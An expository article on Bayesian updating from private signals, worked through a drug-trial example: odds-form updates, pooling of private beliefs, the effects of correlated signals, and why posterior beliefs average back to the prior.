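# Bayesian Updating from Private Signals: Why Posterior Beliefs Average Back to the Prior and Excluded States Stay Excluded

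## What is a private belief, and how does one signal change it?

Bayesian updating is a method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. A person starts with a probability that a statement is true (the prior), observes something that is more or less likely depending on whether the statement is true, and calculates a new probability (the posterior) using Bayes' rule, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English clergyman whose essay on the subject appeared in 1763, two years after his death. Statisticians use it to draw conclusions from data, and philosophers argue over whether rational belief has to obey it. Economists use it to study groups whose members each have information the others lack, such as investors assessing the same company.

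Two properties of Bayes' rule limit what the members of such a group, usually called agents, can come to believe. First, before an agent sees new evidence, the average belief it expects to hold afterward equals its current belief. Second, an agent that assigns a possibility zero probability will continue to do so, however much evidence it sees. Both properties can be derived from a small model with a few lines of arithmetic.

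### The state, the prior and the signals

The model has an unknown state, theta, which equals 1 or 0. In an example from Liang's graduate lecture notes, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), a drug either works (theta = 1) or does not (theta = 0). Nobody observes theta directly. Before seeing any evidence, the agents assign probability p to theta = 1 and 1 − p to theta = 0. This is called a Bernoulli prior because it is a distribution on two values. The running example uses p = 1/5, meaning that one candidate drug in five works.

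Several doctors now try the drug on their own patients, and each keeps the result private. Each result is a signal, an observation whose probability depends on the state. Here the signal is either favourable or unfavourable, and it is correct with probability a = 4/5 in either state. A favourable result therefore has probability 4/5 if the drug works and 1/5 if it is useless. These probabilities of a signal given a state are called likelihoods.

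With more than one agent, the model must also specify how their signals are related. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* (2023) gives the general form, which economists call an information structure. It consists of a set of possible signals for each agent and, for each state, a joint distribution over all agents' signals. Together with the prior, it determines the probability of every combination of state and signals.

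The agents share that entire distribution, which economists call a common prior. Every doctor starts at 1/5 and knows that every trial is right four times in five, so if two doctors end up with different posteriors, they must have seen different results. This is a strong assumption. Part of it is that agents know how the others get their information, but Liang points out that this part is weaker than it looks, because a modeller can always enlarge the state. If one doctor is unsure whether a colleague ran a trial, the state can include whether the trial took place. The agents still need a common prior over the enlarged state.

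Most of the literature also assumes conditional independence, which means that, given the state, one agent's signal carries no information about another's. If the drug works, a good result in one clinic does not change the chance of a good result in another. Sato and Shirakawa (2025), in *Allocating Common-Value Goods*, a study of how to distribute goods of uncertain quality, note that such signals are still correlated before anyone knows the state. In the running example, a doctor with no result of her own puts the chance of a favourable result in a colleague's trial at 1/5 × 4/5 + 4/5 × 1/5 = 0.32. If her own trial has a favourable result, she raises that chance to 0.5, because she now thinks the drug is more likely to work.

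Signals may not be independent given the state. Two doctors who read the same laboratory report, for example, will tend to make the same mistake, whether or not the drug works. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, a survey for mathematicians, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) begin with signals that are independent given the state and equally accurate, then allow unequal accuracy, dependence, or any joint distribution. They also require that any signal possible in one state be possible in the other, so that no signal reveals the state with certainty. Any accuracy strictly between 0 and 1 meets that requirement.

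### Why a Bernoulli prior is not a beta prior

Readers who learned Bayesian statistics through coin tossing often expect a different kind of prior. In the coin problem, the unknown is the coin's bias b, the long-run share of heads, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. The usual prior is a beta distribution with parameters h and t, a curve over that whole interval whose height at b is proportional to b^(h − 1) × (1 − b)^(t − 1). Its mean is h/(h + t). Each head adds one to h, and each tail adds one to t.

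A beta prior with h = 1 and t = 4 has mean 1/5, the same number as the Bernoulli prior on the drug, but with a different meaning. The coin's 1/5 is an average over many possible biases, and a single head raises it to 2/6, or 1/3. In the drug example, 1/5 is the probability that the drug works, and a single favourable result raises it to 1/2, as the calculation below shows. The doctors know how reliable their trials are, whereas the coin tosser is trying to find out how often the coin lands heads. After a thousand tosses, the beta curve will have narrowed around some bias, perhaps 0.37. Since the drug either works or doesn't, a doctor's probability will almost certainly be close to 0 or 1 after a thousand independent trials.

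The running example can be restated with a coin that lands heads with probability either 4/5 or 1/5. The prior probability that the coin favours heads is p = 1/5. A beta prior would instead spread belief over all the biases that this description rules out. The term "Bernoulli" can be confusing here because it also describes single tosses. For example, Mossel and Tamuz use "Bernoulli private signals" to mean two-valued signals that match the state with a fixed probability above one half, so the word refers to the signals and not to the prior.

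### Bayes' rule and its odds form

The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is greater than zero.

Liang advises students to remember the step that leads to Bayes' rule and to let the formula look after itself. The step is that one can split the probability of "A and B" in either order, so that

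P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A).

Dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' rule. Now let A be the event theta = 1 and let B be the event that the agent observes the signal s. The agent can observe s in two ways, with the state true or with the state false, and P(s) is the sum of the two. The posterior q is therefore

q = p × P(s | theta = 1) / [p × P(s | theta = 1) + (1 − p) × P(s | theta = 0)].

The numerator is the chance that the state is true and the agent gets this signal, and the denominator is the total chance of getting the signal. Like P(B), the denominator must not be zero. If the agent gave the signal no chance in either state, the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer.

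The same expression for theta = 0 has the same denominator. Dividing one expression by the other cancels it and leaves the odds form:

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [P(s | theta = 1) / P(s | theta = 0)].

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 1/5 corresponds to odds of 1/4, or one to four. Posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the signal if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so the signal shifts the agent's log-odds by an amount that does not depend on the agent's prior.

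The odds form separates the agent's prior belief from the signal's contribution, since the likelihood ratio does not contain p. The signal's absolute probability does not affect the posterior, which would be the same if the signal were ten times rarer in both states.

Liang uses the formula to explain the common mistake of treating the likelihood ratio as the posterior odds, which psychologists call base-rate neglect. In one example, one person in a hundred has a medical condition. A test comes out positive for 95 percent of those who have it and 5 percent of those who do not, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 19. This is strong evidence, but the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the posterior odds are only 19 to 99. A person who tests positive has about a 16 percent chance of having the condition.

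### One signal in the running example

The table gives the probability of each combination of state and result when p = 1/5 and a = 4/5.

| | Drug works | Drug does not work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Unfavourable result | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A doctor who sees a favourable result can ignore the lower row. The drug works in 0.16 of the remaining 0.32 probability, so q = 1/2. After an unfavourable result, it works in 0.04 out of 0.68, so q = 1/17, or about 0.06. The odds form gives the same answers faster. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by a likelihood ratio of 4 gives even odds after a favourable result, and multiplying them by 1/4 gives odds of 1/16 after an unfavourable one.

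A favourable result from a trial that is right 80 percent of the time therefore leaves the doctor with only an even chance that the drug works. A signal's accuracy is its chance of being right in a given state, before the result is known. Once the result is known, the chance that it is right also depends on the prior. Useless drugs are four times as common as working ones, so the trial gives as many favourable results for useless drugs as for working ones, and a favourable result is right only half the time. An unfavourable result is right 16 times in 17. Across both kinds of result, the trial is still right 80 percent of the time.

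Good news raises the doctor's probability by 0.30, and bad news lowers it by 0.14. But bad news is about twice as likely, so the two posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior of 1/5. On the log-odds scale, the two movements are the same size, because good news multiplies the odds by four and bad news divides them by four.

For other values of p and a, *Belief patterns with information processing* (2024) has the formulas. In the present notation, the posterior is

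ap / [ap + (1 − a)(1 − p)] after a favourable signal, and

(1 − a)p / [(1 − a)p + a(1 − p)] after an unfavourable one.

If a = 1/2, both posteriors equal p, because the result is a coin flip unrelated to the drug. A favourable signal raises the belief when a is above 1/2 and lowers it when a is below 1/2, in which case a sensible agent reads the labels the other way round. The favourable signal leads to a belief of exactly 1/2 whenever a = 1 − p, meaning that the signal's reliability equals the probability the agent initially gave to the state being false. The running example has this feature, which keeps the fractions simple.

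### The private belief

An agent's private belief is the posterior it forms from the prior and its own signal alone. Each doctor's private belief is therefore either 1/2 or 1/17. The term comes from research on herding, where people act in turn and can see what others did before them. Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, take it from Smith and Sørensen (2000), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, and pair it with a "social belief", the probability an agent would reach from other people's actions alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, call the private belief hypothetical because an agent who has also watched others does not act on it alone.

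In all of this work the two states are equally likely at the start, and that changes the numbers. With a flat prior, p = 1/2, the prior odds are 1, and the posterior odds are simply the likelihood ratio. A doctor with a favourable result would then hold a private belief of 4/5, and a doctor with an unfavourable one would hold 1/5. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, put the same fact in logarithms: the log-odds of an agent's initial belief equal the log of the likelihood ratio. Acemoglu and colleagues say that they assume equal chances to simplify the notation, and little else hangs on it. If r is the private belief that starts from a flat prior, then the belief that starts from p satisfies

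q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × [r/(1 − r)].

Using q in place of r can give the wrong answer. In *On uniform boundedness of sequential social learning*, Kavaler (2019) combines a private belief with a public one, the probability that everyone can work out from the history of actions, by multiplying their odds. A public belief of 1/5 and a flat-prior private belief of r = 4/5 give the correct result, 1/2. Replacing r with q = 1/2 gives 1/5, as though the favourable trial had never taken place, because q already includes the prior and multiplying by the public odds counts it again.

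### What the private belief preserves

Real observations have more detail than "favourable" or "unfavourable". Suppose a trial can end with a young patient recovering, an old patient recovering, or no recovery. With a working drug the chances are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With a useless drug they are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8. Each kind of recovery is four times as likely if the drug works, so each leads to a private belief of 1/2. A doctor who recorded only this belief, and not which patient recovered, would lose no information about whether the drug works. Merging the two recoveries into one outcome gives a chance of recovery of 0.8 with a working drug and 0.2 with a useless one, as in the running example.

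The general argument is just as short. Collect all the signals that lead to the same private belief, say x. Given any one of them, the probability that theta = 1 is x. An agent who knows only that one of them occurred has to average over the collection, and an average of numbers that all equal x is x. So

P(theta = 1 | q = x) = x.

If an agent were told only its private belief, and not the signal behind it, its updated belief would equal that private belief. *Omitted Proofs from "Bayesian Learning in Social Networks"*, the appendix to the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, starts from this equality and treats it as part of what a private belief is. Engineers who build speaker-recognition systems know the same property in another form. If a likelihood ratio is itself treated as evidence, the likelihood ratio of that evidence is the same number. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions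 on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) calls this idempotence and traces it to Birdsall's 1966 work on signal detection.

The equality fails for beliefs that do not come from Bayes' rule with the right prior. For example, a doctor who neglects the base rate might announce 4/5 after every favourable trial. A colleague who knows she does this, and has no trial result of his own, would conclude 1/2 when he hears "4/5". The doctor would also conclude 1/2 if someone reminded her how few drugs work.

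Sato and Shirakawa use the result to simplify their model by discarding the original signals and labelling each one by the private belief it produces. They warn that this relies on conditional independence. In an extreme case without it, one doctor sees only the toss of a fair coin, and a second sees the true state if the coin landed heads and the opposite state if it landed tails. For each doctor, every observation is equally likely whether or not the drug works, so both private beliefs stay at 1/5. Yet the two observations together reveal theta with certainty. The private beliefs preserve what each signal reveals about the state but lose what it reveals about the other signal, which is the useful information here. Conditionally independent signals carry no information about each other beyond what they reveal about the state, so the relabelling is safe.

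### How private beliefs are distributed in the two states

Because a private belief is evidence in its own right, one can apply Bayes' rule to it, and the outcome is a tight restriction on how often each belief can occur. Write f1(q) for the probability, or the density if beliefs vary continuously, that an agent's private belief is q when theta = 1, and f0(q) for the same quantity when theta = 0. An outsider who shares the prior and learns only that the agent's belief is q has posterior odds of

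[p/(1 − p)] × [f1(q)/f0(q)].

By the equality above, the outsider's posterior is q itself, so these odds must equal q/(1 − q). Rearranging gives the density-ratio identity:

f1(q)/f0(q) = [q/(1 − q)] × [(1 − p)/p].

The identity holds in the running example. A private belief of 1/2 occurs with probability 0.8 if the drug works and 0.2 if it does not, a ratio of 4, and the right-hand side is 1 × 4. A private belief of 1/17 occurs with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, a ratio of 1/4, and the right-hand side is 1/16 × 4. With a flat prior, the second factor is 1, so the ratio is q/(1 − q). Acemoglu and colleagues and Kavaler both state the identity in that form, with the ratio inverted.

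Ohio State University lecture notes on the paper by Smith and Sørensen give an example in which the signal is a number σ between 0 and 1, with density 2σ in one state and 2(1 − σ) in the other. The likelihood ratio is σ/(1 − σ), so with a flat prior the private belief is σ itself. With a prior of 1/5 it becomes σ/(4 − 3σ). A signal of 0.8 then leads to a belief of 1/2 and a signal of 0.2 to 1/17, as in the running example, but here the belief can take any value strictly between 0 and 1. This makes the private beliefs "unbounded" in the sense of *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021). Changing the scale from σ to q multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio and the identity holds.

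It follows that private beliefs above the prior are more common when the state is true, and private beliefs below it are more common when the state is false. At q = p the ratio is 1, so the belief is no evidence either way. The two distributions also cannot be chosen separately. If f is the overall distribution of private beliefs, before the state is known, then f1(q) = f(q) × q/p and f0(q) = f(q) × (1 − q)/(1 − p). In the running example, a belief of 1/2 has an overall probability of 0.32, so its probability when the state is true is 0.32 × (1/2)/(1/5) = 0.8, as before. *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions* uses this weighting for any finite number of states. Kavaler describes agents by the distribution of their beliefs rather than by their signals, so he requires the identity to hold, because no signal could produce a pair of distributions that violates it.

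Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, draw the further consequence that the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1 when the state is false. For example, a useless drug yields a ratio of 4 one time in five and 1/4 the other four times, so the average is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Because the average is fixed at 1, strongly misleading evidence must be rare.

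They also separate two uses of the identity. It always holds within an agent's own model, because it follows from how the agent computes its beliefs, but it can fail in recorded cases. To use it as a test, they propose collecting trials in which the truth is known, measuring how often the system produced each likelihood ratio in each state, and comparing the frequencies. Suppose doctors reached a private belief of 1/2 only twice as often with working drugs as with useless ones, when the identity requires four times as often. Their trials would be less informative than they think, and only a third of the drugs they rate at 1/2 would work.

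## How do conditionally independent signals combine?

A doctor whose trial had a favourable result puts the probability that the drug works at 1/2. If she then sees a colleague's result, she can apply Bayes' rule again, with 1/2 in place of the original 1/5. For this second step she needs the probability of his result given both the state and her own result. Under conditional independence, her result does not affect the probability of his once the state is given, so his result has the same likelihood ratio as it would on its own, 4 if favourable and 1/4 if unfavourable.

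In symbols, two signals s1 and s2 are conditionally independent if

P(s1 and s2 | theta) = P(s1 | theta) × P(s2 | theta)

both when theta = 1 and when theta = 0. Dividing the equation for theta = 1 by the equation for theta = 0 shows that the likelihood ratio of the pair is the product of the two separate likelihood ratios. The same argument works for any number of signals. If their likelihood ratios are L1, L2, ..., Ln, then

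q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × L1 × L2 × ... × Ln.

The posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the sum of the signals' log-likelihood ratios. Each signal adds a fixed amount, whatever else the agent has seen.

The order of the signals doesn't affect the agent's final belief, even if the signals are dependent, because an agent who has seen both s1 and s2 conditions on the same two facts whichever came first. With dependent signals, though, the agent has to work out a new likelihood ratio for the second signal given the first, while a conditionally independent signal has the same ratio wherever it comes in the sequence.

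Alan Turing explained the rule in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime paper typeset in 2015, with an example that starts from the same prior. In it, one man in five dies of heart failure. A certain man died in his bed, his father died of heart failure, and his bedroom was on the ground floor. Turing's invented statistics give these facts likelihood ratios of 8/3, 12/5 and 10. Their product is 64, and multiplying by the prior odds of 1/4 gives odds of 16 to 1 that the man died of heart failure. Turing preferred to add scores in decibans, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of a ratio. The three facts score 4.3, 3.8 and 10, the prior scores −6, and the total is 12.1. Someone testing a possible cipher key could look up each letter's score in a table and add up the scores.

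### Two signals in the running example

Two doctors' trials can produce three kinds of outcome. The entries below are the prior multiplied by the two likelihoods. For example, 0.128 is 1/5 × 4/5 × 4/5. The middle row covers both ways of getting one result of each kind.

| Results | Drug works | Drug does not work | Total | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both favourable | 0.128 | 0.032 | 0.16 | 4/5 |
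| One of each | 0.064 | 0.256 | 0.32 | 1/5 |
| Both unfavourable | 0.008 | 0.512 | 0.52 | 1/65 |

One result of each kind leaves the belief at the prior, because the factors 4 and 1/4 cancel. As Bikhchandani and colleagues point out, a belief based on equally reliable signals depends only on d, the number of favourable signals minus the number of unfavourable ones. The odds here are 4^(d − 1), so five favourable results and three unfavourable ones lead to a belief of 4/5, just as two favourable results do.

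Opposite results do not cancel if one trial is more reliable than the other. For a favourable result from a trial of accuracy a1 and an unfavourable one from a trial of accuracy a2, *Belief patterns with information processing* has the posterior

a1(1 − a2)p / [a1(1 − a2)p + (1 − a1)a2(1 − p)].

If the favourable trial is right four times in five and the unfavourable one only three times in five, the belief rises from 1/5 to 2/5.

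### Pooling two private beliefs

Doctors may tell each other their conclusions and not their results. Write o for the prior odds, p/(1 − p). The first doctor's private belief has odds o1 = o × L1, and the second doctor's has odds o2 = o × L2. Together they should hold odds of o × L1 × L2. Multiplying o1 by o2 gives o × o × L1 × L2, which has one o too many, because both beliefs already contain the prior. Dividing by it once gives the pooling rule:

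pooled odds = (o1 × o2) / o.

With n agents, one multiplies all their odds and divides by o a total of n − 1 times. Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, credit the formula to a 1982 paper by Bordley and write it in probabilities:

q = (1 − p)^(n − 1) × q1 × ... × qn / [(1 − p)^(n − 1) × q1 × ... × qn + p^(n − 1) × (1 − q1) × ... × (1 − qn)].

The formula contains only the private beliefs and the prior. Nobody needs to know what the trials found or how accurate they were.

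Two doctors who each hold 1/2 have odds of 1. The product is 1, and dividing by the prior odds of 1/4 gives 4, so together they should hold 4/5. Both were undecided, but they should become fairly confident by talking to each other because each has moved from 1/5 to 1/2 on evidence the other has not seen. The pooled belief can even fall on the other side of 1/2 from both private beliefs. Two doctors who each hold 0.4, and so think the drug probably fails, should jointly hold 0.64.

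Two simpler rules give different answers. One averages the probabilities, and the other multiplies the odds but leaves out the division.

| Private beliefs | Correct pooled belief | Simple average | Multiplication without division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 and 1/17 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 1/17 and 1/17 | 0.015 | 0.059 | 0.004 |

An average always lies between the two beliefs, so it misses how independent pieces of evidence reinforce each other. Multiplying the two posterior odds without dividing by the prior odds counts the prior twice. Here the prior is against the drug, so the result is too low in every row. *Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) simulates the same error with a prior of 0.3 and mistakenly describes the result as too high. The extra factor is 3/7, which lowers the odds. Only a prior above 1/2 would make the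 result too high.

One measure of the error is the average squared distance from the correct pooled belief, which Arieli and colleagues show equals the expected increase in squared forecasting error. Weighting the rows by their probabilities of 0.16, 0.32 and 0.52 gives about 0.017 for averaging and 0.021 for multiplication without division. Averaging is therefore slightly more accurate in this example, although it ignores how evidence accumulates.

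Averaging is the right method when the probabilities describe alternative cases, only one of which applies. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", where the answer is yes with probability 0.30 if the speaker means the English city and 0.80 if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If the two readings are equally likely, the probability of yes is the average, 0.55. The doctors' beliefs, by contrast, are based on two pieces of evidence about the same drug.

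Multiplying without dividing is correct if the prior is 1/2, because o is then 1. Ban and Koren (2020), in *A Practical Approach to Social Learning*, allow any prior but define an agent's type as the belief the agent would hold if the prior were 1/2. Like Kavaler, they can therefore multiply the odds of this type by the public odds without a correction.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce also multiplied odds without a prior in *The Probability of Induction* (*Popular Science Monthly*, April 1878). He imagined two independent methods of answering yes-or-no questions, one right 81 percent of the time and the other 93 percent. When they agree, the odds that they are right are 81/19 × 93/7, or about 57 to 1. The same calculation for two of the doctors' trials gives 16 to 1, which is correct for all agreements taken together, since both trials are right with probability 0.64 and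 both are wrong with probability 0.04. But the odds of being right are 4 to 1 for two favourable results and 64 to 1 for two unfavourable ones. Peirce also concluded that an argument with an even chance cannot strengthen another, but with a prior of 1/5, a doctor whose private belief is 1/2 quadruples her colleague's odds.

### Pooling when nobody knows the prior

The probability that results from combining two medical opinions depends on how common the disease is, which the patient may not know. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a woman whose doctors put her chance of having a disease at 70 and 60 percent after running different tests. If the doctors have used Bayes' rule correctly and 15 percent of people have the disease, the pooling rule gives about 95 percent. If half of all people had it, the rule would give about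 78 percent.

The prior can even reverse the answer. Arieli and colleagues point out that two beliefs of 1/2 pool to 1 − p when the prior is p, which gives 4/5 for a prior of 1/5 and 1/5 for a prior of 4/5. Someone who sees only the two beliefs cannot tell these cases apart. Arieli and colleagues therefore look for rules that limit the worst-case extra squared error compared with someone who knows the prior and sees both signals. For two conditionally independent experts, no rule can guarantee an extra error below about 0.0225. Using the average of the two forecasts as a guess at the prior guarantees 0.0260, and Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reach just under 0.0226 with a simple formula based on log-odds. As the number of experts grows, the best guarantee approaches 0.25, which one could get by ignoring them all and always answering 1/2.

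The patient may be better off if her doctors partly neglect the base rate. Kong and colleagues consider experts who include only a fraction of the prior's log-odds in their reports. If the fraction is one half, two reports together contain the prior exactly once, so the patient can multiply their odds to get the right answer without knowing the prior or dividing by it. In the running example, a doctor with a favourable result would report odds of 1/2 × 4 = 2. Each doctor's own forecast is wrong, but two such reports multiply to 4, the correct pooled odds.

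### Why the signals are still correlated

While the state is unknown, the doctors' results are still correlated. A favourable first result raises the chance of a favourable second one from 0.32 to 0.5, and an unfavourable first result lowers it to about 0.24.

The chance of two favourable results is therefore 0.16, and not 0.32 × 0.32, which is about 0.10. The difference is the covariance of the two results, scored 1 for favourable and 0 for unfavourable, and for any prior and accuracy it equals

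p(1 − p) × (2a − 1)².

This is zero only if the agents already know the state or the trials are pure noise. Ignoring the correlation can produce a probability above 1. If one multiplies the likelihoods correctly in the numerator of Bayes' rule but uses 0.32 × 0.32 as the denominator, the probability that the drug works after two favourable results is 0.128/0.1024, or 1.25.

Private beliefs have the same correlation. If two agents hold beliefs q1 and q2 with overall probabilities f(q1) and f(q2), then according to Arieli and colleagues the chance that they hold this pair of beliefs is

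f(q1) × f(q2) × [q1q2/p + (1 − q1)(1 − q2)/(1 − p)].

For two beliefs of 1/2, the bracket equals 1.5625, and 0.32 × 0.32 × 1.5625 = 0.16, as before. The formula requires conditional independence. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) studies which joint distributions of beliefs are possible without it.

### When conditional independence fails

Suppose the second doctor ran no trial and copied the first doctor's favourable result. Both doctors hold a belief of 1/2, and the pooling rule gives 4/5 because it counts the same result twice. The correct belief is still 1/2. If there is an even chance that the second doctor copied, a second favourable result has probability 0.9 if the drug works and 0.6 if it does not. Its likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the belief rises to 0.6 rather than 4/5.

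*Tell Me Why* (2025) gives a formula for partly overlapping signals in a model where their log-likelihood ratios are normally distributed and every pair has the same correlation ρ given the state. In the correct posterior, the sum of the t log-likelihood ratios is multiplied by 1/(1 + (t − 1)ρ). This is ordinary addition when ρ = 0, while all t signals together count as one when ρ = 1. When ρ = 1/2, two signals count as one and a third, and no number of signals counts as more than two.

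The rule fails if the signals are dependent in even one of the states. Turing required independence both among men who died of heart failure and among men who did not. Suppose the two trials err independently if the drug works, but if it is useless, a contaminated batch misleads both trials or neither. Each trial alone is still right four times in five. Two favourable results now have probability 0.64 if the drug works and 0.2 if it is useless, so the posterior probability that it works is 4/9, lower than the 1/2 that follows a single favourable result. After one favourable result, a second was certain if the drug was useless but only 80 percent likely if it worked, so the second result is weak evidence against the drug.

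The pooling rule can also miss evidence entirely, as it would for the two doctors whose observations reveal the state only when combined. In a version of that example with prior 1/2, one agent sees the toss of a fair coin, and the other sees the same face if theta = 0 and the opposite face if theta = 1. Both private beliefs stay at 1/2, so the pooling rule returns 1/2, even though the two observations together reveal theta. The two signals are independent without conditioning on theta, since all four combinations have probability 1/4, but given theta each one determines the other. The doctors' trials are independent given the state but dependent without conditioning on it, so neither kind of independence implies the other.

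*Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) uses this structure to show that no rule for combining forecasts can guarantee anything useful without some restriction on the signals. Both agents always report 1/2, so their reports contain no information to combine. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the two signals as informational complements, meaning they are worth more together than separately. The doctors' trials are substitutes, because the second is worth less than the first. The expected squared error of the best forecast is 0.16 without a trial, 0.118 with one and 0.085 with two.

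Neyman and Roughgarden find that, under a stronger version of the substitutes condition, someone who knows the prior can improve on plain averaging by increasing the average's distance from the prior by a fixed factor. With two experts, plain averaging guarantees about 71 percent of the improvement available from full information, and this adjustment raises the guarantee to about 76 percent. A fixed factor is still only an approximation, because the right factor depends on the results. In the running example, it is 2 after two favourable results, which turns a rise of 0.3 into 0.6, and 0 after one result of each kind.

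The coin example also shows a limit on what agents can learn by discussing their beliefs. Mossel and Tamuz present a theorem for conditionally independent signals. If agents have exchanged enough information that their beliefs are certain to coincide, the shared belief is the one they would have reached by sharing all their signals. Two doctors who both happen to hold 1/2 don't yet meet this condition, since other results would have given them different beliefs. Once they announce their beliefs, each can infer the other's result and move to 4/5. A colleague who saw only whether they prescribed the drug might learn less. In the coin example, both agents hold 1/2 whatever they see, so they agree from the start and learn nothing from announcing their beliefs.

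### Several yes-or-no states

Suppose there are several candidate drugs, each with its own state, and the states are independent under the prior. The first drug works with probability p1, the second with probability p2, and so on. An agent can update each probability separately if the likelihood of everything it has observed splits into one factor per drug, with each factor depending only on that drug's state. The likelihood splits this way if every trial tests one drug and the trials are conditionally independent given all the states. The states then remain independent after the update. For ten drugs, the agent needs to track only ten probabilities, although there are 1,024 combinations of working and useless drugs.

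Separate updating fails if the prior links the drugs. If two of them belong to the same chemical family, a good result for one may also raise the probability that the other works. Separate updating can also fail with an independent prior if an observation depends on two drugs at once. Suppose a patient takes two drugs, each with a prior probability of 1/5 of working, and recovers exactly when at least one of them works. Recovery has probability 0.36, and it raises the probability that each drug works to 0.2/0.36, or about 0.56. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.31 that both work, but the correct probability is 0.04/0.36, or about 0.11. If the agent later learns that the first drug works, that fully explains the recovery, and the probability that the second works returns to 1/5.

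In the extreme case, an observation changes none of the separate probabilities. Suppose two states are independent and each has prior 1/2, and a signal reveals only whether they are equal. Each state still has probability 1/2 afterwards, so an agent that kept only the two separate probabilities would record no change. But anyone who remembers the signal and later learns one state will also know the other.

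## Why do posterior beliefs average back to the prior?

Weighted by their probabilities, a doctor's two possible beliefs after one trial average to the prior of 1/5. The sum shows why:

0.32 × 1/2 + 0.68 × 1/17 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20.

The product 0.16 is the probability that the drug works and the trial goes well, and 0.04 is the probability that it works and the trial goes badly. These are the only two cases in which the drug works, so their probabilities must add up to 1/5.

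### Two proofs

The same thing happens with any finite number of possible signals. Let q(s) be the posterior after signal s. Its contribution to the average is q(s) times the probability of s, and Bayes' rule has that same probability in its denominator:

P(s) × q(s) = P(s) × [p × P(s | theta = 1) / P(s)] = p × P(s | theta = 1).

Adding this up over all signals gives p times the sum of P(s | theta = 1). That sum is 1, because some signal must occur if theta = 1, so the average posterior is p. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) gives the proof in this form. A signal with probability zero has no posterior, but leaving it out doesn't change the average because it never occurs.

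A pair of trial results also counts as one signal with several possible values. With the probabilities and posteriors for two trials, the average is

0.16 × 4/5 + 0.32 × 1/5 + 0.52 × 1/65 = 0.128 + 0.064 + 0.008 = 0.20.

The second proof uses the law of iterated expectations, which is a rule about averages of averages. A school can find the average height of its pupils by averaging the class averages, provided it weights each class by its size. Signals sort the possible cases into classes in the same way. Since theta is either 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that it equals 1. That expected value is p before the signal and q(s) within the class of cases where the signal is s, so

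E[E(theta | signal)] = E(theta) = p.

This argument does not require a finite list of signals or any assumption about how the signals depend on one another. In the example where a contaminated batch causes false results in both trials of a useless drug or in neither, two favourable results (probability 0.288) raise the belief that the drug works to 4/9, one result of each kind (0.064) raises it to 1, and two unfavourable results (0.648) lower it to 1/81. The average belief is still 0.20.

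The average must use the agent's own probabilities. If half of all candidate drugs worked but the doctors believed that only one in five did, their beliefs after one trial would average 0.28 instead of 0.2. The beliefs must also come from Bayes' rule. If a doctor with the same prior neglected the base rate and announced 4/5 after a favourable result and 1/5 after an unfavourable one, her announced beliefs would average 0.39, even when weighted by her own probabilities for the two results.

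The converse is false, because some agents who don't follow Bayes' rule also have beliefs that average back to the prior. A doctor who ignores every result stays at 0.20. Another who moves only half as far as she should ends at 0.35 or 0.13, which also average 0.20. Metodiev and colleagues prove that only Bayes' rule meets a stronger requirement, apart from differences that have probability zero. The average belief must match the Bayesian probability within every set of possible outcomes, as well as across all of them. When the list of outcomes is finite, this result is nearly immediate, because a single outcome is itself a set. As they acknowledge, the requirement also takes Bayesian probabilities as its standard from the start.

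### A sequence of signals

Now let the results arrive one at a time. Let q be the agent's current belief and q′ its belief after the next signal. The current belief acts as the prior for the next update, so either proof gives

E[q′ | everything seen so far] = q.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Aldous (2013), in *Using Prediction Market Data to Illustrate Undergraduate Probability*, explains the idea with a gambler who makes a series of fair bets. Whatever has happened so far, the gambler's expected fortune after the next bet equals the current fortune. Aldous also cites the general theorem that the probability of a fixed event, recalculated as information accumulates, is always a martingale. Joseph Doob, a mathematician who did much to develop the theory, described learning as a fair game between man and nature.

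In the running example, a doctor whose belief is 1/2 after a favourable first result is equally likely to move to 4/5 or back to 1/5 after the second, and these average 1/2. If the first result is unfavourable, the doctor's belief is 1/17. It then rises to 1/5 with probability 4/17 and otherwise falls to 1/65, so the probability-weighted average is 1/17.

Chaining these steps shows that the property holds over any number of trials. Before the first trial, the doctor's expected belief after a hundred trials is 1/5, although by then her actual belief will almost certainly be close to 0 or 1.

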